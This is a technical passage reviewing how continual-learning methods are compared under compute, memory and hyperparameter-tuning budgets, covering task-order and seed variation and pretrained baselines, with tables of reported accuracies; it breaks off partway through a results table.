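The study allowed distillation too few updates. Its appendix counts the older model's forward pass as half an update, but the correct share is a third, which the same appendix uses for selection. Counts of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in a later paper, *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026), support the correction. Plain replay needed the equivalent of six forward passes for each arriving batch, three to update on the new images and three to update on the replayed ones. Learning without Forgetting needed eight, so it should get three quarters as many updates as plain replay.

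The number of updates is a fair unit only if all methods use the same batch size. Prabhu and colleagues used batches of 1,500 images, and each update takes six times as much computation as an update on 250 images. When they tried smaller batches, they raised the number of updates so that every run still processed 150,000 images per step.

Counting only backward passes leaves out the extra forward passes that distillation and selection require. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (2024) avoids this by adding up all the FLOPs used in training, including those used to calculate importance weights, and converting the total into an equivalent number of plain updates.

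Wall-clock time covers all the work a method does, but it also depends on the hardware and the code. In van de Ven's tests, for example, EWC's running time depended heavily on how the code calculated the importance values. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) at least removes the hardware difference by measuring computation on a single model of graphics card. A paper that reports both FLOPs and time lets readers see whether a method is slow because of its code.

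### Why equal epochs are not equal compute

The length of an epoch depends on the training set, which differs between methods. Harun, Gallardo and colleagues (2023), in *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?*, compared published methods on ImageNet-1K, split into ten tasks of 100 classes. They counted each method's backward passes, one per image visit, excluding the first task. Each of the other nine tasks has about 128,000 new images, and most of the methods add 20,000 exemplars, so one epoch on each of the nine tasks totals about 1.33 million image visits. Dividing the counts by this total gives the epochs in the table.

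| Method | Backward passes on single images, in millions | Epochs per task | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline joint training | 115.3 | 90 | 89.1 |
| iCaRL | 79.9 | 60 | 44.0 |
| BiC | 119.9 | 90 | 73.2 |
| WA | 133.2 | 100 | 81.1 |
| Dynamically expandable representation | 213.2 | 160 | 82.9 |
| REMIND | 58.8 | Not comparable | 79.4 |

BiC and the offline run both trained for 90 epochs, but BiC used 4% more backward passes, even when its first task isn't counted, because it went through the exemplars again in every task. REMIND, a replay method that freezes the early layers and stores compressed features instead of images, came within two points of WA's top-5 accuracy with less than half the backward passes. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest scores.

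Counting only backward passes understates the compute used by dynamically expandable representation. By the tenth task, its nine frozen older networks also process every image, so each update takes as much compute as about 12 forward passes instead of three. The average over the nine tasks after the first is about eight. If the frozen networks are full-size and the program doesn't save their outputs, the method uses about five times as much compute as offline training, but less than twice as many backward passes.

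Methods trained for the same number of epochs can also differ in memory use. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes an add-on for existing methods that splits the usual number of epochs into two phases. The paper calls the training budget comparable on that basis, but the add-on roughly doubles the memory.

The number of epochs can determine which method performs best. In *Forget Less, Retain More*, Alssum, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained plain replay and dark experience replay on Split CIFAR-100 with ten tasks.

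| Exemplars | Plain replay, 10 epochs | Dark experience replay, 10 epochs | Plain replay, 50 epochs | Dark experience replay, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.8 | 24.1 | 21.6 | 33.6 |
| 1,000 | 26.8 | 21.1 | 29.6 | 42.6 |
| 2,000 | 35.6 | 19.9 | 36.3 | 51.9 |

With 2,000 exemplars, dark experience replay leads plain replay by 15.6 points after 50 epochs per task but trails it by 15.7 after ten. Plain replay gained almost nothing from the extra 40 epochs. In the short runs, dark experience replay oddly got worse as its buffer grew, so the settings may explain part of the reversal. The paper lists one learning rate for each method and buffer size, with no separate values for the short runs.

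### Plain replay with all data stored

Prabhu and colleagues considered training far more expensive than storage, so they let every method keep all past data but capped the updates at each step of the stream. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1K, and the data arrived in 20 steps.

Two of the three streams began with the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K already in storage and added 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes. The new images came in random order in one stream and class by class in the other. Training on these two streams was capped at 400 updates per step, enough to visit about half the stored images in the first step and a quarter in the last. The third stream had 580,000 landmark photographs from 10,788 classes, ordered by upload time, and a cap of 100 updates.

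The baseline was plain replay that drew batches from all the stored data, with every class equally represented. The paper calls it "Naive", but it is not naive sequential training. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 20 steps.

| Stream | Updates per step, plain replay | Updates per step, distillation | Plain replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, shuffled | 400 | 267 | 55.9 | 54.9 |
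| ImageNet, class by class | 400 | 267 | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| Landmarks | 100 | 67 | 35.7 | 26.4 |

Correct accounting would have given distillation 300 and 75 updates, 12% more than it got. This could matter on ImageNet, where the gaps are about one point. It probably wouldn't on landmarks, where a tenfold increase in the cap, from 40 to 400 updates, still left a gap of 3.9 points at the last step, down from 11.4. At 400 updates, each step allows about one pass over all the stored photographs. Prabhu and colleagues take the narrowing as a strong sign that distillation failed for lack of compute. Plain replay still led when they raised the cap to 1,200.

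Selecting images with compute-heavy rules did worse than drawing them uniformly at random. The best of the three rules, which grouped images by their features and sampled from the groups, did worse on all three streams. According to the paper's text, these rules got 50 updates per step on landmarks, but its table of settings lists 100. If the table is right, the rules did worse despite using more compute than the budget allowed.

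Corrections to the last layer, such as BiC and WA, add almost no computation, so they received the full number of updates. Two of them led in the early steps of the shuffled stream, but none beat plain replay consistently. The results also held when the researchers cut the landmark stream into 50 or 200 steps and kept the total number of updates the same.

Unlimited storage explains much of this outcome. Plain replay with every past image is incremental joint training with a limited compute budget, so no data is missing. Distillation was designed to compensate for missing data, and here it uses a quarter of its compute on outputs that the stored images make largely unnecessary.

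### An oracle with a summed budget

Prabhu and colleagues matched the oracle's budget to the methods' total instead of training it to convergence. At step $t$ the oracle trains on all the data so far with

$$C_{\text{oracle}}(t)=C\times t$$

updates, where $C$ is the cap per step. On the ImageNet streams the oracle gets 400 updates at step 1 and 8,000 at step 20, the same number that a continual learner has made by then. The only difference is that the oracle spends them all after the data has arrived.

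If a continual learner and the joint-training oracle both draw images uniformly from the ImageNet streams, the learner sees an image from the first step about 6.8 times by the end, and an image from the last step 0.25 times on average. The oracle sees each image five times. Its lead therefore includes the benefit of even exposure, which no method can get if it must make its updates as the data arrives.

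The oracle and the continual learner get the same number of updates for each model, but not over the whole stream. Training a new oracle at every step would take 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 84,000 updates, 10.5 times as many as the continual learner uses. The right comparison depends on how often the owner needs an up-to-date model. Verwimp and colleagues compare only the next round of training, but they point out that the savings from continuing an old model matter most when retraining happens repeatedly.

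### Streams that don't wait

In 2023, Yasir Ghunaim and co-workers proposed a test in which slower methods train on less data. New batches keep arriving while a method trains, and the method must classify them with its current model. According to Arockiaraj and colleagues, a method that needs $k$ times as much computation as plain replay trains on only one batch in $k$, and a simple baseline beat more sophisticated methods.

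Arockiaraj and colleagues made the test stricter by fixing the compute available between two arrivals, so plain replay can fall behind too. For a method that needs $F_{\text{req}}$ FLOPs per batch when only $F_{\text{avail}}$ are available, the ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{F_{\text{req}}}{F_{\text{avail}}}$$

and the method skips $\rho-1$ batches for each one it trains on, or none if $\rho$ is 1 or less. They set the high budget at three forward passes per arriving batch and the low one at one. Plain replay needs six, so it trains on half the batches under the high budget and a sixth under the low one.

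The table shows online accuracy, the share of arriving images that the model classifies correctly before it learns their labels. CLEAR-100 contains photographs that show how the appearance of objects changed over the years. RWalk is a weight penalty related to EWC, and GSS chooses which examples to store by comparing their gradients. aL-SAR saves compute by freezing layers during training. All runs started from networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K.

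| Method | Cost per batch, in forward passes | CIFAR-10, high budget | CIFAR-10, low budget | CLEAR-100, high budget | CLEAR-100, low budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 6 | 64.4 | 54.0 | 73.1 | 52.2 |
| ER-ACE | 6 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 76.6 | 62.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 8 | 63.2 | 51.3 | 69.6 | 44.7 |
| RWalk | 12 | 57.6 | 46.8 | 60.6 | 30.6 |
| MIR | 15 | 49.3 | 39.0 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
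| GSS | 36 | 40.3 | 28.2 | 30.6 | 4.8 |
| aL-SAR | Varies | 61.6 | 55.7 | 65.6 | 58.1 |
| DuoCL | Fits the budget | 64.8 | 64.3 | 84.0 | 83.9 |

Among the methods that use a fixed amount of computation, accuracy falls almost in step as that amount rises. MIR slightly beat plain replay in the comparison by Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues, which paused the data stream until each method finished its update. Here the stream does not pause while MIR makes a trial update and scores candidate images before each real update, and MIR trails plain replay by 15 to 35 points.

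But plain replay doesn't always win under a compute cap in the table. ER-ACE uses the same compute and beats it on CLEAR-100 by 3.6 points under the high budget and 10.5 under the low one. aL-SAR trails plain replay on both datasets under the high budget but leads on both under the low one.

Tripling the compute budget raised the accuracy of DuoCL, the paper's own method, by at most 0.5 points on these streams, because most of its learning needs no backward pass. The network already calculates features to classify each arriving batch. DuoCL adds them to running totals and calculates the last layer directly from those totals, using about a hundredth of the low budget. A second process uses the remaining compute to train the deeper layers on a sample of recent images, then adjusts the totals to the changed features. The small gain from a larger budget suggests that the pretrained features and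 this last layer account for most of the accuracy.

A model can score well on online accuracy by repeating recent labels, because neighbouring images in a stream of uploaded photographs often show the same thing. Hammoud et al. (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, propose testing on images from slightly later in the stream, where this similarity no longer helps. By that measure, methods generalised better under several compute budgets when they kept and reused past data. Ranking methods by online accuracy alone could therefore undervalue replay.

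### How far the verdict reaches

Prabhu and colleagues conclude that no existing method beat their baseline, but they tested only methods that add distillation, selection rules or last-layer corrections to replay. They left out weight penalties such as EWC. They also excluded several selection methods, including MIR and GSS, because these did not scale to large datasets or worked only in class-incremental streams.

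A compute cap should hurt EWC less than distillation, because EWC's penalty adds little work to each update. That small overhead wouldn't help EWC tell old classes from new ones, and adding EWC to replay gives mixed results. In Alssum and colleagues' 50-epoch runs with 1,000 exemplars, adding EWC raised plain replay from 29.6% to 31.4% but cut dark experience replay from 42.6% to 19.5%.

The researchers left out most architectural methods because they need task labels or separate sets of classes. As a partial substitute, they trained only the last layer, with three times as many updates. This ended 23.7 points below full training on landmarks, or 9.5 points below with a network pretrained on more images. The result is little evidence about PackNet or progressive networks, which also train their deeper layers. A compute cap would probably hurt growing networks most, since every new task increases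 the compute needed for each update.

The assumption of free storage holds best for long training runs. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that training on the CLEAR benchmark costs about $100 and storing it costs a few cents a month. For the capped ImageNet stream, they estimate $35 for training and $10 a month for storage, so the total storage cost exceeds the training cost in the fourth month. They also reject privacy as a reason to limit the buffer, because others have reconstructed training images from a network's weights alone. Deleting the images therefore isn't enough to protect privacy, but an owner who must delete them still can't use this baseline.

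The ranking can reverse when the buffer is small. Dark experience replay beat plain replay by 12 to 16 points in the 50-epoch runs above, where both had at most 2,000 exemplars.

Supporters of selective replay have also responded under the paper's own assumptions. *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (Smith, Valkov et al., 2024) keeps all past data and treats compute as the limit. At each update, its method tests a few examples from every old task to estimate how much of the task the model has forgotten, then replays more from the tasks it has forgotten most. The replayed examples replace new ones, so the batch doesn't grow. To make up for the time these tests take, the method makes fewer updates, so that its running time roughly matches that of training on new data only.

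The table shows the final loss on a scale where 0 is the loss of a model retrained on everything and 100 is the loss of the starting model, so lower is better.

| Task sequence | New data only | Uniform replay | Selected replay, matched time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet (photographs, clip art and other styles) | 54.7 | 30.4 | 26.7 |
| Medical images | 82.4 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| Synthetic images | 52.1 | 35.9 | 35.4 |
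| Text, with a language model of 7 billion weights | 137.5 | 44.1 | 14.6 |

Selection won here but lost in the earlier study, probably because it took much less compute this time. It used about 7% of the running time on DomainNet and 11% on text, while the selection rules that Prabhu and colleagues tested used half the budget. The gain on text is large, but the gains on medical and synthetic images are about one point or less. These smaller gains may be noise, since they were measured on 500 test examples per dataset and reported without the spread between runs.

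Alssum and colleagues found another helpful addition that takes little compute. Their loss term rewards confident answers on each image and an even spread of answers across classes, and it needs only the outputs the network has already calculated. With 1,000 exemplars, plain replay with this term reached 35.7% after ten epochs per task, compared with 29.6% after 50 epochs without it. Compute caps therefore penalize only the additions to replay that need a lot of compute.

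### Capping memory and compute together

Most of these studies limit one resource and leave the other loose. DuoCL's training sample shows how the two limits interact. The method collects images over a window of $K$ batches, each with $b$ images, and trains on them $s$ times. The number of images it may keep is

$$m=\min\left(Kb,\;\frac{Kb\,F_{\text{avail}}}{s\,F_{\text{slow}}},\;\frac{M}{2}\right)$$

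rounded down, where $F_{\text{slow}}$ is the cost of training once on a batch and $M$ is the memory cap in images. The cap is halved because one sample is in use while the next one fills up. Take windows of ten batches with ten images each, one training pass, and a training cost of three forward passes per batch. Under the low budget, compute allows 33 images. A memory cap of 500 then makes no difference, but a cap of 50 cuts the sample to 25. A larger buffer helps only until compute becomes the tighter limit.

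The cap in DuoCL covers images but not the running totals its classifier uses. For the ResNet-18 used on CIFAR, which has 512 features, the larger table of totals has 512 × 512 entries and takes about 1 MB at four bytes per entry, as much as 341 CIFAR images.

Published buffer sizes can leave out far more than this. Harun and colleagues point out that most of the ImageNet methods they compared also store all the images of the current task while training on it, which raises their storage from 3 GB for the exemplars to more than 22 GB. REMIND doesn't store the current task and needed 2 GB.

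*CLIMB* (2026), a paper on learning from unlabelled image streams, gives every compared method except PCMC the same number of backward passes and a memory of 2,500 images. PCMC needed substantially more backward passes, even without its usual pretraining phase, and its memory grew to between 6,000 and 15,000 image patches. The paper includes PCMC only as an indicative reference. It also notes that patches of 60 × 60 pixels are hard to compare with whole images. A memory cap in bytes would remove this difficulty.

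## Hyperparameter tuning, repeated runs and reporting

A compute budget usually covers the final training run but not the earlier runs used to choose hyperparameters. These are values that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, the strength $\lambda$ of a penalty or the weight of the loss on old data. A comparison that gives every method the same memory and number of updates can still be unfair if researchers tried 90 combinations of hyperparameters for one method and ten for another.

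### The usual protocol

Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, describe how most papers tune their methods:

1. The researchers split a dataset into tasks, each with its own training, validation and test images.
2. They choose one combination of settings, train on the whole sequence and measure accuracy on the validation images of all tasks.
3. They repeat this for every other combination.
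4. They keep the best combination, train with it on the same sequence and report the accuracy on the test images.

Many papers report accuracy on the same images they used to choose hyperparameters. Cha and Cho list the original papers on BiC, WA, PODNet and dynamically expandable representation (DER) among them.

Running the full task sequence once for each hyperparameter combination breaks the rule that the learner can't see past or future data. The first combination has already trained on task 10 before the second starts on task 1, so the settings used for task 1 depend on data that has not arrived yet. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, consider training one network per combination in parallel and choosing at the end. This needs only one pass through the tasks, but 90 combinations would require storing 90 networks, plus validation images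 from every task.

A longer search also gives a method more chances of a lucky score. Suppose all combinations of settings are equally good, and validation accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 90 about 2.5 points too high. Training again and testing on new images removes this bias, but a method with more settings still has the advantage that it can adapt more closely to one dataset and one order of classes.

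### Tuning without future data

The alternative that needs the least compute is to try every combination on the first task only and keep the best one for the rest. With 90 combinations and ten equal tasks, this means training on a task 90 times instead of 900 before the final run. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses this approach. It argues that poor tuning protocols distort replay methods most, since they also have buffer settings to tune, but methods without a buffer still have a learning rate and often a penalty strength to tune.

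You can't choose EWC's penalty strength $\lambda$ by tuning on the first task, because there is no earlier task to protect and every value gives the same result. A protocol in *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) avoids this by reserving a separate group of tasks for tuning. Tuning may use many passes over those tasks, but each method then gets a single pass over the remaining ones.

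De Lange and colleagues tune again at every task, using only that task's data. They first train the current network on the new task without protection against forgetting, at several learning rates, and record the best accuracy $A^*$. Then they train with the continual-learning method, starting from very strong protection. If accuracy on the new task falls below $(1-p)A^*$, they multiply the protection strength by $\alpha$ and train again. They set $p=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, and later tasks start from the reduced strength.

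Suppose unprotected training reaches 50% on the new task and the method must reach 80% of that, or 40%. EWC might score 25% with $\lambda=400$, 34% with 200 and 41% with 100, so the search stops at 100. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) uses the same procedure but requires 95% of the unprotected accuracy, which would be 47.5% here. The search would then continue to a weaker penalty, perhaps 25. Two papers can therefore cite the same procedure but favour stability to very different degrees.

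Lee and colleagues object that the procedure requires researchers to know whether raising each setting favors accuracy on old tasks or new ones, and how the settings interact. The procedure also suits only settings that control forgetting.

*Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* equalises tuning effort by running 200 trials per method. Each trial's score is a weighted sum of accuracy on the first task, on the current task and on all tasks so far. This discourages settings that only preserve old tasks or only learn new ones, although the weights must also be chosen.

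### A study that found little difference

Lee and colleagues compared tuning hyperparameters on the whole sequence with first-task tuning and three protocols that tune again at every task. They tested five replay methods with 5,120 exemplars on four image datasets. No protocol was consistently best. In class-incremental learning, first-task tuning scored on average only 0.62 points lower than tuning on the whole sequence. Accuracy still varied widely between hyperparameter combinations, so the choice of settings did matter.

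The average does not show how the methods differ. For each method, the table shows the number of combinations searched and the average change in class-incremental accuracy when first-task tuning replaced whole-sequence tuning. ESMER is a replay method that learns less from examples with unusually large errors. DER++ is a variant of dark experience replay, not of DER.

| Method | Combinations | Average change, in points |
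|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 10 | +0.2 |
| ER-ACE | 10 | −0.5 |
| iCaRL, three datasets | 10 | −0.8 |
| ESMER | 30 | −0.3 |
| DER++ | 90 | −2.4 |

The iCaRL row omits CORe50 because the published figures for that dataset are identical to those for CIFAR-100, probably through a copying error.

DER++, which had the largest hyperparameter search, lost the most when tuning was limited to the first task. On CORe50 it led ESMER by 6.8 points after whole-sequence tuning but trailed it by 1.0 after first-task tuning. On Tiny ImageNet it fell from second place to fourth. Five methods are too few to prove that the size of the search was the cause, and DER++ barely changed on the two CIFAR datasets.

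All five methods use replay, so the study doesn't test weight-penalty methods, where first-task tuning should fail most clearly. The first task also came from the same dataset as the later ones, which makes it a good guide to them.

### Cha and Cho: tuning on one dataset, testing on another

Cha and Cho tuned hyperparameters on one dataset and tested on another with the same number of tasks and classes per task. For each method, they drew 30 random combinations of hyperparameter values and trained each on five class orders, 150 runs in all. They kept the combination with the best balance of final and average incremental accuracy, then used it to train on five class orders of the second dataset. The whole study took more than 8,000 experiments.

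The main test used two separate sets of 100 random ImageNet classes, each split into ten tasks. Each method had 2,000 exemplars. PODNet penalises changes in the network's intermediate features. FOSTER adds a network for each new task and then compresses the result.

| Method | Final accuracy, tuning classes | Final accuracy, new classes | Average incremental accuracy, tuning classes | Average incremental accuracy, new classes |
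|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.78 | 44.27 | 59.85 | 61.49 |
| BiC | 54.22 | 58.77 | 67.31 | 71.81 |
| WA | 54.67 | 59.89 | 69.54 | 72.93 |
| PODNet | 55.35 | 57.48 | 68.74 | 71.76 |
| DER | 63.31 | 70.23 | 72.93 | 77.12 |
| FOSTER | 58.36 | 61.46 | 71.99 | 68.41 |
| MEMO | 57.91 | 61.94 | 71.25 | 71.35 |

FOSTER's average incremental accuracy was 2.5 points above WA's on the tuning classes but 4.5 points below it on the new classes. MEMO's was 1.7 points above WA's on the tuning classes and 1.6 points below it on the new ones. Cha and Cho conclude that these newer methods do worse than older ones on unseen data. In final accuracy, however, FOSTER and MEMO still beat WA on the new classes, by 1.6 and 2.1 points respectively.

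The original papers on FOSTER, MEMO and BEEF had reported small leads over DER. DER's final accuracy on the new classes was 8.8 points higher than FOSTER's and 8.3 points higher than MEMO's. But DER was already ahead of both on the tuning classes, even with the published settings, so tuning and testing on the same data can't fully explain why their leads disappeared. With six tasks, BEEF led DER by 2.5 points on the tuning classes but trailed it by 0.7 on the new classes. With ten tasks, BEEF's training broke down for some seeds.

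A cleaner test keeps the evaluation dataset fixed and changes only the data used for tuning. The table shows final accuracy on 50 CIFAR-100 classes split into six tasks, after tuning on either the other 50 CIFAR-100 classes or 50 ImageNet classes.

| Method | Tuned on CIFAR-100 | Tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.00 | 42.28 |
| BiC | 58.22 | 39.65 |
| WA | 61.37 | 56.14 |
| PODNet | 62.62 | 61.33 |
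| DER | 67.98 | 64.76 |
| FOSTER | 66.45 | 65.31 |
| MEMO | 64.64 | 50.58 |

MEMO beats WA by 3.3 points in the first column and trails it by 5.6 in the second, possibly because of its training settings. The search on CIFAR-100 chose a batch size of 32 and 160 epochs, while the search on ImageNet chose a batch size of 512 and 120 epochs. On the small CIFAR-100 tasks, the ImageNet settings give about a twentieth as many updates, so the choice of tuning data also changed the compute budget.

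The same happened with pretrained networks. EASE, which adds a small adapter for each task, reached 78.33% on one half of ImageNet-R when its hyperparameters were tuned on the other half, but 63.36% when they were tuned on bird photographs. RanPAC scored between 80 and 81% in both cases.

The search may also have been too small for some methods. It tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, out of 5,000 for plain replay and 50 million for FOSTER. Thirty draws have a 79% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations, however many combinations are possible. But if complicated methods work well with only a tiny share of combinations, this protocol penalises those methods, which the usual protocol favours. Cha and Cho also gave all methods the same number of exemplars, although DER's stored networks take up much more memory.

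The protocol requires many training runs, and it assumes that the owner can predict the number and size of future tasks and find a similar dataset. Cha and Cho acknowledge both limitations.

### Tuning the baselines and the oracle

Copying published settings for the older methods and tuning only the new one can give the new method an unfair lead. On the ImageNet tuning classes, BiC reached a final accuracy of 39.61% with its published settings, below plain replay's 41.21%. After 30 tuning trials each, BiC reached 54.22% and plain replay 44.78%. With the copied settings, BiC's correction to the last layer would have seemed not to help.

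The naive run needs a hyperparameter search too. Van de Ven and Tolias searched for the best penalty strength for EWC but used one fixed learning rate for every run, so the naive run and the oracle had no tuned settings. In a comparison by Hsu and colleagues, changing the optimiser improved the naive run by more than EWC did, which suggests that leaving the naive run untuned can matter. Repeating De Lange and colleagues' first step at every task avoids the problem with little extra compute, because it amounts to a naive run with a tuned learning rate.

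The oracle can use validation images from every task, since it already trains on all the data. Tuning it less than the continual-learning methods makes those methods look better than they are, as does training it too briefly. Equal tuning effort can mean the same number of trials or the same compute, and these differ when one method takes five times as long to train. Reporting both lets readers judge whether the comparison is fair.

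### Seeds and class orders

Random seeds change the starting weights and the order of training images. Task order is a separate and usually larger source of variation. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, trained small networks on three tasks, each of which involved sorting striped patterns into two groups. Swapping the last two tasks changed average forgetting by 11 points and average accuracy by 6. In sequences of six tasks, retraining with a new seed changed forgetting by about 0.5 points, and a new order changed it significantly more. ContinualDrive also found that order mattered more than seed.

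Some kinds of method are more sensitive to task order than others. *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually* (2022) tested five orders of question types in visual question answering. Final accuracy varied by more than 15% for naive training, by 10% for EWC, and by less for replay methods. Testing a single order can therefore make a regularisation method look unusually good or bad while hardly affecting the results for replay.

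Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, tested all 90 ways to arrange six CIFAR-100 classes into a sequence of three two-class tasks. They compared the results with those from three random orders, the number that papers commonly use.

| Method | Lowest of 90 | Highest of 90 | Lowest of 3 | Highest of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.50 | 39.00 | 26.17 | 27.50 |
| DER | 16.83 | 45.50 | 24.17 | 34.17 |
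| iCaRL | 36.33 | 53.33 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| L2P (pretrained) | 71.83 | 92.50 | 83.83 | 87.33 |
| RanPAC (pretrained) | 98.50 | 98.83 | 98.67 | 98.83 |

The three orders happened to give identical scores for iCaRL, although its true range was 17 points. For EWC, the worst case estimated from them was 2 points better than DER's, but the true worst case was 4.3 points worse. The spread is understated partly because a common formula, described by Lai and colleagues, divides the sum of squared deviations by three, which makes the variance a third too small on average. Dividing by two corrects this.

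They also calculate that estimating a method's mean accuracy to within 10 points on 100 classes would take about 20,000 random class orders. This bound is much too pessimistic because it grows with the number of possible orders. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for the mean of a random sample, gives 185 orders, however many are possible. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across orders, ten orders are enough to estimate the mean to within about 3.6 points.

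A few random orders will probably miss the worst cases, though. Three orders have a 14% chance of including one of the worst 5%, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 orders. Lai and colleagues construct an easy and a hard order from the similarity of the class names, then add a random one. This method found the true minimum of 12.50% for EWC, but for DER it found 26.35%, which was further from the true minimum than the result from three random orders. Averaging the easy, hard and random orders also doesn't estimate typical accuracy.

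Researchers don't agree on what makes a task order hard. Lai and colleagues found that accuracy usually rose when neighbouring tasks contained similar classes, whereas Bell and Lawrence found the least forgetting when neighbouring tasks were far apart. Their definitions of distance differ, and Lai and colleagues also changed which classes shared a task.

### How many runs a difference needs

For two methods with independent runs, a standard approximation gives the number of runs per method:

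$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the true difference between the methods. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when the methods don't differ. Bell and Lawrence used pilot runs and the same two rates to choose their number of task sets, then discarded the pilot runs.

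| Standard deviation between runs | Difference of 1 point | Difference of 2 points | Difference of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 points | 63 | 16 | 7 |
| 4 points | 251 | 63 | 28 |

The smallest entries are slightly too low, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. In Cha and Cho's test on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, MEMO beat FOSTER by 0.7 points, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.7. Confirming a difference that small would take about 200 independent runs of each method.

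Even 20 runs of each method can be too few. In van de Ven and Tolias's domain-incremental test on Split MNIST, EWC led naive training by 4.7 points over 20 runs, with standard errors of 1.90 and 2.04. The lead is 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. About 55 runs of each method would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the 5% significance level. Standard errors shrink as runs are added, so readers who mistake them for standard deviations will think the runs agreed much more closely than they did. Here the standard deviations are about 8.5 and 9.1 points, which is $\sqrt{20}$ times the standard errors.

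Testing all methods on the same class orders reduces the number of runs needed. If two methods each vary by 4 points between orders but the gap between them varies by only 1, about eight shared orders can detect a 1-point difference, compared with 251 independent runs. The gap's smaller variation probably helps explain why rankings can stay the same when accuracy varies widely. Zhou and colleagues followed the common practice of shuffling the classes once, with random seed 1993. They then repeated one CIFAR-100 test with five other seeds, and the ranking didn't change.

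*PatchAdaNet* (November 2026), a paper on learning new classes without labels, reports seed and order variation separately. On miniImageNet, its convolutional network scored between 20.9% and 24.4% on four of five class orders and 14.2% on the fifth. The mean was 20.5%, with an interval of 15.8% to 25.2%. Without the fifth order, the mean would have been 22.1% and the method would have looked stable.

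### The CLEVA-Compass

In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021) propose a one-page chart for reporting how a method was tested. They argue that applications differ too much for one set of rules, so papers should disclose their choices instead. The inner part of the chart is a star plot with 11 axes, such as whether the method keeps an episodic memory, sees each example once or works without task labels. On each axis, a mark on the inner circle means the method has that feature with supervision, and a mark on the outer circle means it has it without supervision.

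The outer part of the chart lists 15 measures, including task order, optimisation steps, stored data, memory, compute time, forgetting and backward transfer, and researchers mark the ones a paper reports. Mundt and colleagues filled in the chart for five methods tested on similar image datasets. One was built for training spread over many devices and another for streams that contain unknown classes, so comparing accuracies directly would mean little.

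A mark on the compass shows that a paper reports a figure but not what the figure is, so two papers with buffers of 200 and 20,000 images get the same mark for stored data. The compass also has no entry for the tuning protocol, the number of seeds or the training of the oracle. Mundt and colleagues leave tuning and error bars to a general reproducibility checklist for machine learning, which they recommend using alongside the compass.

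They provide a template, a program for drawing the chart and a public repository for completed charts. At publication, the repository held only their own five examples. There seems to be no count of how many papers have used the chart since. Lai and colleagues cite the compass as earlier work on evaluation but describe their own set-up in ordinary text.

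## Comparisons that start from a pretrained model

In much recent work, every method starts from a large network pretrained on millions of images or a vast amount of text. The network already has most of the features the method needs, so the method's score depends mainly on how good those features are and how little it damages them, whereas a method that starts from random weights has to learn useful features and then keep them.

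### How the three kinds of method change

With a pretrained network, using a low learning rate, making few updates or training only a small part of the weights can have much the same effect as EWC's weight penalty. LibContinual argues that a penalty on the whole pretrained network often restricts it too much, and recommends penalties on small added modules instead.

Architectural methods now mostly add such modules. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

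$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension of $B$ and $A$ is 8, the two matrices contain 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. A method can therefore train a separate pair for every task while adding few weights. Other methods, such as L2P, learn prompts. Without a task label, both kinds of method have to choose which pair or prompt to use for an image, the same difficulty that limits progressive networks and PackNet.

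The frozen network also provides a strong baseline with no further training. A nearest-mean classifier passes every training image through the network once, averages the features $\phi(x)$ of the $n_c$ images in each class $c$, and assigns a test image to the class with the closest average:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x\in c}\phi(x),\qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\min_c\lVert\phi(x)-\mu_c\rVert$$

The averages don't depend on the order in which the classes arrive. For a network with 768 features, each average takes up 3,072 bytes, the same as one CIFAR image. Momeni and Liu claim to have matched joint training with KLDA, which refines the same idea.

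Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a nearest-mean classifier on frozen pretrained features in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*. It reached 88.53% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, more than most published methods that started from the same pretrained network. The published figure for L2P was 83.83%. A method that trains on top of a frozen network should therefore beat this classifier on the same features, since otherwise its training has not improved accuracy.

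### LibContinual's single-pass results

In December 2025, Li and colleagues tested 20 methods on streams that show each image once, in batches of ten. The table shows final accuracy in class-incremental learning for 12 of them.

| Method | Start | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Random weights | 5.27 | 5.00 | 1.52 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Random weights | 9.22 | 7.49 | 2.38 |
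| iCaRL | Random weights | 16.16 | 10.54 | 2.98 |
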